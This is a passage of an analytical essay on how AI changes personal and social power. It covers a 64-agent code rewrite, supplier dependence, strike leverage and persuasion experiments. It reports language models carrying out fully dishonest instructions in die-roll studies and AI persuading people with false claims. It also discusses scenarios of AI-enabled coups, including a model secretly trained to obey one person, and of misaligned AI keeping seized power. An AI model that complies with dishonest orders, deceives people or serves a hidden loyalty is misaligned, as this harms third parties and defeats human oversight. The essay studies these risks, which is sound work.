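4. Further workflows repaired the code until it passed Bun's existing tests on six combinations of operating system and processor.

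At the peak, 64 instances ran at once. Two minutes into the full translation, some of them began undoing each other's work, so Sumner had the workflow's instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible. He read the output, and when something went wrong he usually changed the process instead of correcting the code by hand. The computing would have cost an outside customer about $165,000. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, three would have cost $600,000.

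Sumner has an interest in the rewrite's success because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the rewrite advertises its model. The estimate of three engineers for a year is also his own. But there is outside evidence that the result works. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, searched the copy of Anthropic's coding tool on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust files from the new Bun. Sumner reports 19 cases in which the translation broke something that had worked, all since fixed.

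In Emerson's terms, Sumner would once have depended on other people for the translation. Three engineers would have had to agree to a year of dull work, and users would have had to accept a year without improvements. With AI, he needed neither. The rewrite also made Bun less dependent on the people who maintain Zig. Sumner writes that, until very recently, a project like his could not change its programming language. The day after he published his account, Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that when Sumner was younger, he used to jump into problems he "was not yet equipped to solve". Sumner can ignore this criticism more easily now that Bun is leaving Zig.

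The example is less clear than it looks. Sumner had not been asking three engineers to do the rewrite, because he had assumed it was impossible. Much of what he gained was therefore "power to", the ability to do something new, rather than freedom from anyone in particular. He also relied on a great deal of other people's work. The tests he used to check the translation had accumulated over years, and the model was a version that Anthropic had not yet released. A freelancer with the same idea in May 2026 would not have had the model or, probably, the $165,000.

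The heads of AI companies describe this kind of gain in grander terms. Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) sets out Meta's plan to give everyone an AI far more capable than any human. He wrote that AI could become "a tool for personal empowerment" or a force for replacing large parts of society, and that Meta wanted the first. PPC Land's *Meta CEO unveils personal superintelligence vision for everyone* (2025) quotes another line of the letter, in which people direct this power "towards what they value in their own lives".

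Zuckerberg's vision is close to personal power, and closer still to personal control, since it is about steering one's own life. He also has a commercial interest in promoting it. He does not explain here how an AI for everyone would affect the relations between its users. If a landlord and his tenant both have one, each may get better at what he does without becoming any freer of the other. Zuckerberg also says that Meta would deliver the technology to billions of people through its own products, so all of them would depend on Meta for it.

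### Command without subordinates

Sumner's working days in May look more like management than freedom. He gave orders, checked the results, had one group of workers criticise another and changed the rules when the work went badly, as a manager of 64 people does. This suggests that AI gives some users a third kind of power, which is command of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on someone's instructions).

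A person who commands AI agents gets labour from them, as a boss does from subordinates, but without having subordinates or whatever might have restrained the boss. This is not social power as psychologists define it, because the user controls no person. It is also more than personal power, since a hermit with a vegetable garden has a lot of freedom but commands nothing.

| Possible restraint on a boss | Human staff | AI agents |
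|---|---|---|
| They refuse an order | Some do, at a risk to their jobs | Some systems refuse some requests |
| They resign | Yes | No, though the supplier may cut off access |
| They tell others what the boss did | Yes | Only if someone reads the records |
| The boss needs their goodwill | Usually | No |
| The boss feels responsible for them | Often | Probably seldom |

Lammers, Stoker and Stapel expected social power to make people attentive because it ties them to those they control, and Overbeck and Park found that people in charge felt responsible for those under them. Neither reason applies to a user directing AI agents. The user might still feel powerful, since Galinsky and colleagues' word puzzles changed students' behaviour without giving them anybody to command. If giving orders to a machine has a similar effect, the user would feel in control without having anyone to exploit or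 look after.

The danger would then be to people outside the arrangement. An accountant who wants a clerk to hide a client's income has to find one who will do it. If an AI system does it without objecting, the tax office is no longer protected by the chance that a clerk will refuse.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested something close to this. They published the experiments in *Nature*. In the basic task, people saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and a higher report earned them more money, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine report for them. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine:

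- With explicit rules, they specified what it should report for each roll.
- With training data, they chose examples for it to learn from, some more honest than others.
- With a goal, they set how far it should aim for accuracy or for profit.

About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had a machine do it, about three quarters were honest if they had to write explicit rules for it. Only 12 to 16 per cent were honest if they set it a goal, and the rest steered it towards profit. The share who were honest when they used training data fell between those two.

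The pattern does not arise just because people who wanted to cheat chose to use the machine. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the effects held whether delegation was voluntary or compulsory.

However, the comparison does not isolate the machine's effect, because a goal is vaguer than a rule. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" knows that she is lying, while someone who asks for profit can tell herself that the details were up to the machine. Without any AI, a sales director who sets an impossible target and never asks how his staff met it can tell himself the same thing about them.

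Other experiments by Köbis and colleagues compare machines with people more directly. Participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent or for a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. They did not always ask the machines to cheat more than they asked people to, but the machines were far more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Ethical warnings made the models comply less often but usually did not stop them altogether.

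So a person who commands agents can do more harm than an equally bad person who commands staff, because human staff may refuse a bad order if it troubles their conscience. Most of the experiments in which power seemed to corrupt measured only what the powerful person chose, but a boss has usually needed someone else's help to turn a dishonest wish into a dishonest result.

The study is limited as evidence about power. The cheating cost the researchers money and hurt no identifiable person. The study measured honesty, so its results can't show whether people cheated because they felt in charge, felt unobserved or felt that the machine had done it. The models also date from 2025 at the latest, and suppliers can reduce a user's command over agents by training models to refuse more often.

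### Depending on the supplier

The pensioner no longer needs her nephew, but she now depends on an AI company. If she has only replaced one dependence with another, it's misleading to say that AI has given her personal power. The same applies to Sumner, whose employer provides his agents. Like a middle manager, he has workers below him and someone above him, but his workers are AI agents.

A dispute between OpenAI and SpaceX shows how a supplier can use its position. Cursor is a tool for writing software with AI that offers models from several companies. According to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French report, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in mid-August 2026 for $60 billion. On 28 August OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with its models. It said it could not be confident that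 SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It proposed 12 November as the end date, which gave 76 days' notice, the most that the contract provided for.

Cursor's users had broken no contract. IDC pointed out in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that they could still connect Cursor to supported OpenAI models through their own accounts. But Cursor would lose its contractual access to new models such as Astra, OpenAI's most capable.

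On 12 November OpenAI extended access without naming a new date. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. Under it, Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained wider access to Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections on how people may use the models and what they produce. Neither company disclosed the price.

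The outcome can support either view of dependence. The users lost nothing, and they might have switched to another company's model if they had. But for three months they couldn't know this, and their wishes had little influence. Clubic reports guesses about why OpenAI relented, including that it wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent it data centres. If these are right, the users kept their tools because two large companies needed each other, which is leverage over OpenAI that a single programmer paying a monthly fee doesn't have.

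Governments can cut off access too. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely reports that when he met Sumner in San Francisco, the model that had translated Bun was unavailable because of US export controls. If this had happened in the middle of the translation, Sumner would have had half a program in Rust and no quick way to finish it, even though he worked for the company that made the model.

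Relying on one supplier is a different sort of risk from relying on several people. Take a designer who needs five kinds of help and gets each from a different person. In any year, each of the five has a one in ten chance of letting her down, independently of the others. She then moves everything to an AI supplier that has only a one in fifty chance of cutting her off. (All these numbers are invented.)

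| | Five people | One supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of help she loses in an average year | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 |
| Chance of losing all five in the same year | 0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 |

On average she is better off with the supplier, and she may well feel freer, since nobody has let her down lately. But she is 2,000 times as likely to lose everything at once. The supplier also has more leverage over her than any of the five people had, because it can threaten to cut her off completely, or raise its price by nearly as much as the whole arrangement is worth to her.

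A second supplier would reduce the risk to one in 2,500 if the two failed independently, though export controls might well affect both. A model she could run on her own computer would be safer still, if it were good enough. Keeping in touch with the five people would also help, but that is hard once she no longer needs them. She becomes more dependent on the supplier if they find other clients or she forgets what they taught her, even if the service stays the same.

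The supplier's hold also differs from the nephew's. A company with millions of customers is unlikely to care how the pensioner spends her money. It won't sulk, and she owes it no favours. But it can set rules for everyone, change the product or steer the advice it gives her. She has replaced close, personal control with a distant kind that she may notice less even where it affects her more.

### Separating the kinds of power in AI users

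A survey that asks people whether AI makes them feel "empowered" can't distinguish these accounts, because someone who feels freer, someone who enjoys giving orders and someone who has finished her work early might all say yes. Psychologists' existing questionnaires would need changes too. Kim and May's item "People take orders from me" would not measure a user's command of agents. Their item "I can ignore others when I make my decisions" might make the designer think of her five former helpers and not of the company that replaced them.

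A better test would follow self-employed people for some months, after assigning them at random to one of four groups:

- One group would get an AI system that can carry out tasks.
- Another would get the help of a human assistant, worth the same amount.
- A third would get that amount in cash. This is the neutral condition, since any gift may put people in a good mood.
- The last would get the AI system along with a warning that the supplier could withdraw it at a week's notice.

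Participants would rate separately how free they felt of clients and colleagues, how free they felt of the companies they relied on, how much they controlled other people, and how much they felt in command of whatever did their work. Researchers should also measure dependence by what people do. They could offer people money to give up the AI system for a month and see how much each person wanted, then do the same for the colleague each person found most useful.

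| If AI mainly gives its users | Compared with the cash group, AI users would |
|---|---|
| Personal power | feel freer of colleagues and clients, and ask little to give up a colleague's help |
| Command of agents | feel as much in command as those with a human assistant, but less responsible for anyone |
| A new dependence | feel freer of colleagues but less free of companies, and ask more each month to give up the AI |

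These results could occur together, and their sizes would show which mattered most. The study would need about 1,600 people to detect a small difference between any two groups.

It should also measure behaviour. Participants could have a chance to overcharge a client, either directly or by instructing their assistant or AI system. If those with AI overcharged more often only when they acted through it, the cause would be delegation, as in the die-roll experiments. If they also overcharged more often directly, having AI would have changed how they treat people.

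At the end of the study, the researchers would take the AI system away from half of those who had it and ask the same questions a month later. People who had kept their old contacts and skills should return to about where they started. Anyone who felt less free than before the study would have given up more independence than they gained.

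## How a capability gained through AI can become power over others

AI made the pensioner less dependent on her nephew but gave her no power over him. A capability gained through AI becomes social power only when it changes what other people do or what happens to them. It can do this by improving someone's bargaining position, removing the need for people who might refuse an order, making someone more persuasive, or making it easier to do harm. Each route works differently for an ordinary user, a firm and a government.

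### Leverage

Ana got more money from Ben once she had other work and he still needed her drawings. AI gives one side this kind of leverage when it improves that side's alternatives more than the other's.

A translation agency might earn £10,000 a day and pay its 20 translators £4,000 in total. (These figures are invented and leave out other costs.) On each day of a strike, the agency would lose £6,000 in profit and the translators would lose £4,000 in wages. If AI could do half of the work well enough for the clients, the agency would still earn £5,000 a day during a strike, so it would lose only £1,000 a day, while the translators would still lose £4,000. The agency could then hold out much longer, even if it never used the AI while the translators were working. If the AI could do more than 60 per cent of the work, the agency would make more money with no translators than with all of them.

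*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that unions will lose leverage in this way, and that firms and workers will stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace. At first this might help the translators who remain, because fewer people would train to compete with them. Later it would leave workers with fewer skills to fall back on. The paper does not measure how AI has changed bargaining between employers and staff.

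AI also improves the workers' alternatives. A translator who once needed the agency to find clients, send invoices and check her drafts might do all this with AI and leave. She gains less if the agency has something AI can't give her, such as a name clients trust. Rival agencies can buy the same AI, so much of the money saved may go to clients through lower prices.

An employer that no longer needs its staff at all also loses its control over them, as Ana lost her leverage over Ben once she could do better alone. Who gains power over the former translators then depends on whom they rely on next. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if governments support people by sharing out the wealth AI produces, they gain economic leverage over those people.

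However, old people in many democracies already live largely on state pensions, and governments are reluctant to upset them because they vote. A government has much less power over people who depend on its payments if they can vote it out. The leverage that Kulveit and colleagues fear would therefore be most dangerous if governments also stopped needing the public's consent.

The leverage an ordinary user gets from AI is usually small. A homeowner who uses AI to check a builder's quote can bargain with the builder, but the builder can still work for someone else. A large employer that can do without any one of its workers has an advantage over thousands of people at once.

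### Replacement

Rulers have always needed soldiers to protect them and officials to carry out their orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need them in three ways:

- They need taxes, so they have a reason to educate people and help them earn.
- They need soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government.
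- They need officials and judges, who use their own judgement when they apply the law.

Charles Tilly argued that states' dependence on their people pushed them to become more responsive. A government that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had to offer schools and political rights.

Suppose a ruler orders 500 soldiers to fire on a crowd, and each has a one in a hundred chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that they all obey is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 150. One refusal may not stop the shooting, but it shows the others that they can refuse too. Suppose the ruler instead has 500 armed drones, all running copies of one AI system. They will probably all obey or all refuse. Even if the system refuses such orders nine times in ten, the ruler faces no refusal one time in ten. It is also far easier to replace or retrain a system that refuses than to replace an army.

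The ruler in this example gains personal power first, because he no longer depends on his soldiers. But the soldiers also restrained him, so no longer needing them gives him more control over everyone else. This is the clearest way personal power could turn into social power.

#### The comparison with oil

The worry about taxes is called the "intelligence curse", after the idea that natural resources can be a curse for the countries that have them. A government that lives on oil money does not need to tax its people, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. AI could be even worse than oil, because it does not run out and might do the work of the soldiers and officials whom oil states still have to keep loyal.

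Rich countries are far from this position. In 2022, all taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The evidence from oil is also mixed. Econbrowser's *Is a Natural Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?* covers 113 countries between 1970 and 2024. Where fuels and minerals made up half of exports, growth was about 0.9 per cent a year lower than in a country without resources. Over 54 years, that would leave an economy almost 40 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. But slow growth doesn't necessarily mean bad government. The economists Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad found that resource wealth neither improved nor damaged a country's institutions, according to *Debunking the 'curse of oil'* (2008). Orihuela (2017), in *Institutions and place*, describes a growing consensus that resources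 have mixed effects and that institutions are central, but Daw (2025), in *Natural resources and development*, says the statistical studies still lack a consensus.

The effects can vary greatly between countries. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats with oil money spend it on their people when they fear a revolt.

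Their explanation isn't reassuring about AI. If Oman's sultan built hospitals because his subjects could have risen against him, a ruler whose AI could detect every plot would have less reason to build them. An oil state needs little tax from its people but still has to recruit guards from among them, while a government with capable enough AI might need neither taxes nor guards from its people.

Norway has oil too, but it was a stable democracy with honest officials before anyone found oil there. Countries with similar institutions may be able to tax AI companies without neglecting their people, as long as those institutions still function once AI does much of their staff's work.

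#### Seizing power with few helpers

Replacement could also happen suddenly. People who plan a coup normally need many others to take part, or at least not to resist. If AI could do the work of soldiers, hackers and officials, a small group might need almost no help from others. A head of state could have military systems built that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to obey him, and it might still do so after an army adopted it. Or the heads of a company could keep its most capable system for themselves.

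Nobody has carried out a coup in this way, so the argument rests on what future systems might do. With few human helpers, the plotters would have to trust AI systems that they couldn't easily check, and a system able to seize a country for them might not hand it over. Armies would also first have to give AI control of enough weapons, which would give parliaments time to demand systems that obey the law instead of a particular person. Parliaments might not use this time well, since each government would also worry about falling behind its rivals.

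#### Who ends up with the power

Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, worries more about them than about the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a coup would leave power with fewer people. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he agrees that the slow loss could concentrate power among a relatively small number of owners, executives and officials. But he sees little reason to think that these people would lose power too, unless the AI systems were misaligned, pursuing aims their makers didn't intend.

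Kulveit and colleagues think leaders could keep their titles but lose control. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, until all they did was approve the systems' proposals. Kulveit and colleagues also published their argument as a conference paper called *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

In the online debate that followed, people who shared this fear mentioned British monarchs, in whose name the government still acts although they decide very little. Others replied that kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed. Davidson's critics therefore need to explain why powerful people wouldn't resist. A leader might knowingly accept the loss because handing decisions to AI would make him richer and safer for the rest of his life.

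Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether anybody gains the influence that ordinary citizens lose. In both accounts, citizens lose influence over the government because it no longer needs them, so the dispute matters less to most people than it seems.

#### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people act on what they expect, as when customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. If workers and voters expect AI to make them powerless, they may strike, protest or elect governments that restrict it long before it can replace them. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sharp break in society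 caused by people's expectations of advanced AI.

This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as the default. But Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed, and he says his historical comparisons only illustrate patterns. Kulveit and colleagues also reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and they cite the tobacco industry, which did this for decades.

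Timing probably matters most. Soldiers, officials and workers can resist effectively while governments and employers still need them. If they wait until AI has taken over most of their work, a strike will barely hurt the other side, just as it barely hurt the translation agency.

### Persuasion

The best evidence that AI gives its users direct influence comes from experiments by Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 18,978 online conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026.

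In the first three experiments, each participant rated agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned participants at random to a written conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that discussed a non-political topic. They didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person. Conversations with persuaders lasted about 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the proposal again.

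The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the researchers paid prizes of up to £1,000 to the best of the selected groups. The debaters included four world champions, who helped choose the proposals and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the unrelated chat | Extra points for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
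| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of people.

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, read their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. This did not clearly improve their results, although the AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points. Each figure compares only people in the same experiment.

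The AI did no better than the coached debaters once the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Before that, it had written 294-word replies in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The restricted AI also made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more. Because the restriction changed both speed and length, the experiment cannot show which mattered, but it suggests that the AI won by supplying more material, not through a special talent for rhetoric.

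False claims persuaded participants about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner had made false claims. Someone who changes her mind because of accurate facts is arguably as free as before, but someone persuaded by false claims she had no chance to check has lost some control over her own opinions.

The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

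Most of the persuasive effect faded. In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might make a change of opinion last, but this study did not test that.

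#### Who could use this influence

An ordinary user with a persuasive AI still has to find people willing to talk to it. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, or about £2.80 for each 14-minute conversation, so reaching a million people at this rate would cost £2.8 million. If humans did the persuading, they would also need about 233,000 hours, a year's work for about 130 people. At the £140 an hour that the canvassers received, this would add nearly £33 million. AI removes most of the cost of the persuaders but not the cost of the listeners.

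A political party, a large company or a government often already has people's attention through an app, a customer list or a service they can't avoid. So Hackenburg and colleagues expect that AI could give more influence to those who already have a lot. But they also say cheap persuasion could help small charities and campaigners compete with richer rivals.

Even if both sides in a dispute had the same AI, its supplier could decide which positions it would argue for. The supplier would then have much more power over the result than either side, and would not need to persuade anybody openly.

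The experiments also didn't test the effect of relationships, because all the persuaders were strangers to the participants. The pensioner may trust her nephew's opinion of a politician more than any amount of information from a machine.

### Harm

A person can also gain power over others by threatening them. Someone who can shut down a hospital's computers has power over the hospital, even though it needs nothing from him except to be left alone. AI could give this power to people who lack the skill to break into computer systems themselves, or let skilled people attack many more systems at once.

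In 2026 tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that the most capable models could carry out simulated cyberattacks on their own and that this ability was growing quickly. In September, OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its own safety rules. It said it would give the full cyber capabilities to only a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

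Doing damage is easier than controlling people. A vandal who wipes a company's files affects its future but can't control what it does. To control it, he has to make a demand, convince the company that he will stop if it complies, and collect what he wants without revealing who he is. A simulated attack tests only whether an attacker can do the damage.

An ordinary user who wanted to extort money might have little to lose, but he would lack the strongest tools. A firm that had those tools would risk its business if it used them to threaten anyone. But governments already have people who break into other countries' systems, and they can keep their operations secret. AI would mainly let them do more with fewer people, which would also leave fewer who could object or tell a journalist.

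### What stops capability from becoming control

Several things can stop these routes, but most of them restrain an individual more than a large organisation.

| Limit | One ordinary user | Firm | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others have similar AI | Usually strong | Strong against rivals, weaker against staff | Strong against other states, weak at home |
| Targets can defend themselves | Fairly strong | Depends on the target | Weak against its own citizens |
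| Law | Strong | Fairly strong, though firms can lobby | Depends on independent courts and officials |
| Suppliers' rules | Strong | Weaker if the firm can switch or build its own | Weak if it can give the supplier orders |
| Wanting only autonomy | Common | Matters less because of competition | Matters less because office brings command |

These ratings are judgements, since no study has compared the limits directly.

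Equal access to AI works best against leverage, as when Ana's and Ben's options both improved. It does less against replacement, because a citizen who has the same AI system as the army still can't stop a government from replacing soldiers with drones. Equal access also doesn't let everyone get the same amount of work done. A person who spends £20 a month on AI and a company that spends £20 million may use the same model, but the company can run far more copies of it.

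An AI that can find a security flaw in a hospital's software for an attacker can also find it for the hospital, which can protect itself if it looks first and has someone to fix the flaw. Letting a small group of testers use a dangerous capability early could give defenders this head start. It would also give the group an advantage over everyone else, so much depends on who chooses its members. Wider access would reduce that advantage but let more people do harm. With a small group, it is at least possible to monitor the people who have access.

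Laws against fraud, blackmail and unfair dismissal already cover much of what an individual or a firm might do to others with AI. Laws restrain a government only if judges will rule against it and officials will obey those rulings. A government that replaced judges and officials with its own AI systems would weaken that restraint. So control of the AI in courts, police forces and armies may matter more than most rules about how citizens use chatbots.

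Suppliers can cut off a customer or make a model refuse a request, though the die-roll experiments suggest that refusals are only a partial safeguard. Setting these limits also gives suppliers power. A user who can't make an AI write threats is less dangerous to others, but the company that decides what counts as a threat gains influence over both the user and the people the user might have threatened.

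Many people may not want to control anyone. In studies by Van Dijke and Poppe and by Lammers and colleagues, people mostly wanted power in order to be free. If this is also true of AI users, most will stop relying on help they used to need and leave other people alone. But a few can still do a lot of damage. If only one user in 10,000 wants to harm others, a system with ten million users has 1,000 who do.

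People's wishes also count for less inside an organisation. The head of the translation agency may like her staff and not want to run their lives. But if rival agencies replace their translators with AI and cut their prices, she may have to choose between dismissing hers and closing. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on governments, because a state that kept people in every post might fall behind one that did not. An individual can stop once she has enough freedom, unless her living also depends on keeping up with competitors.
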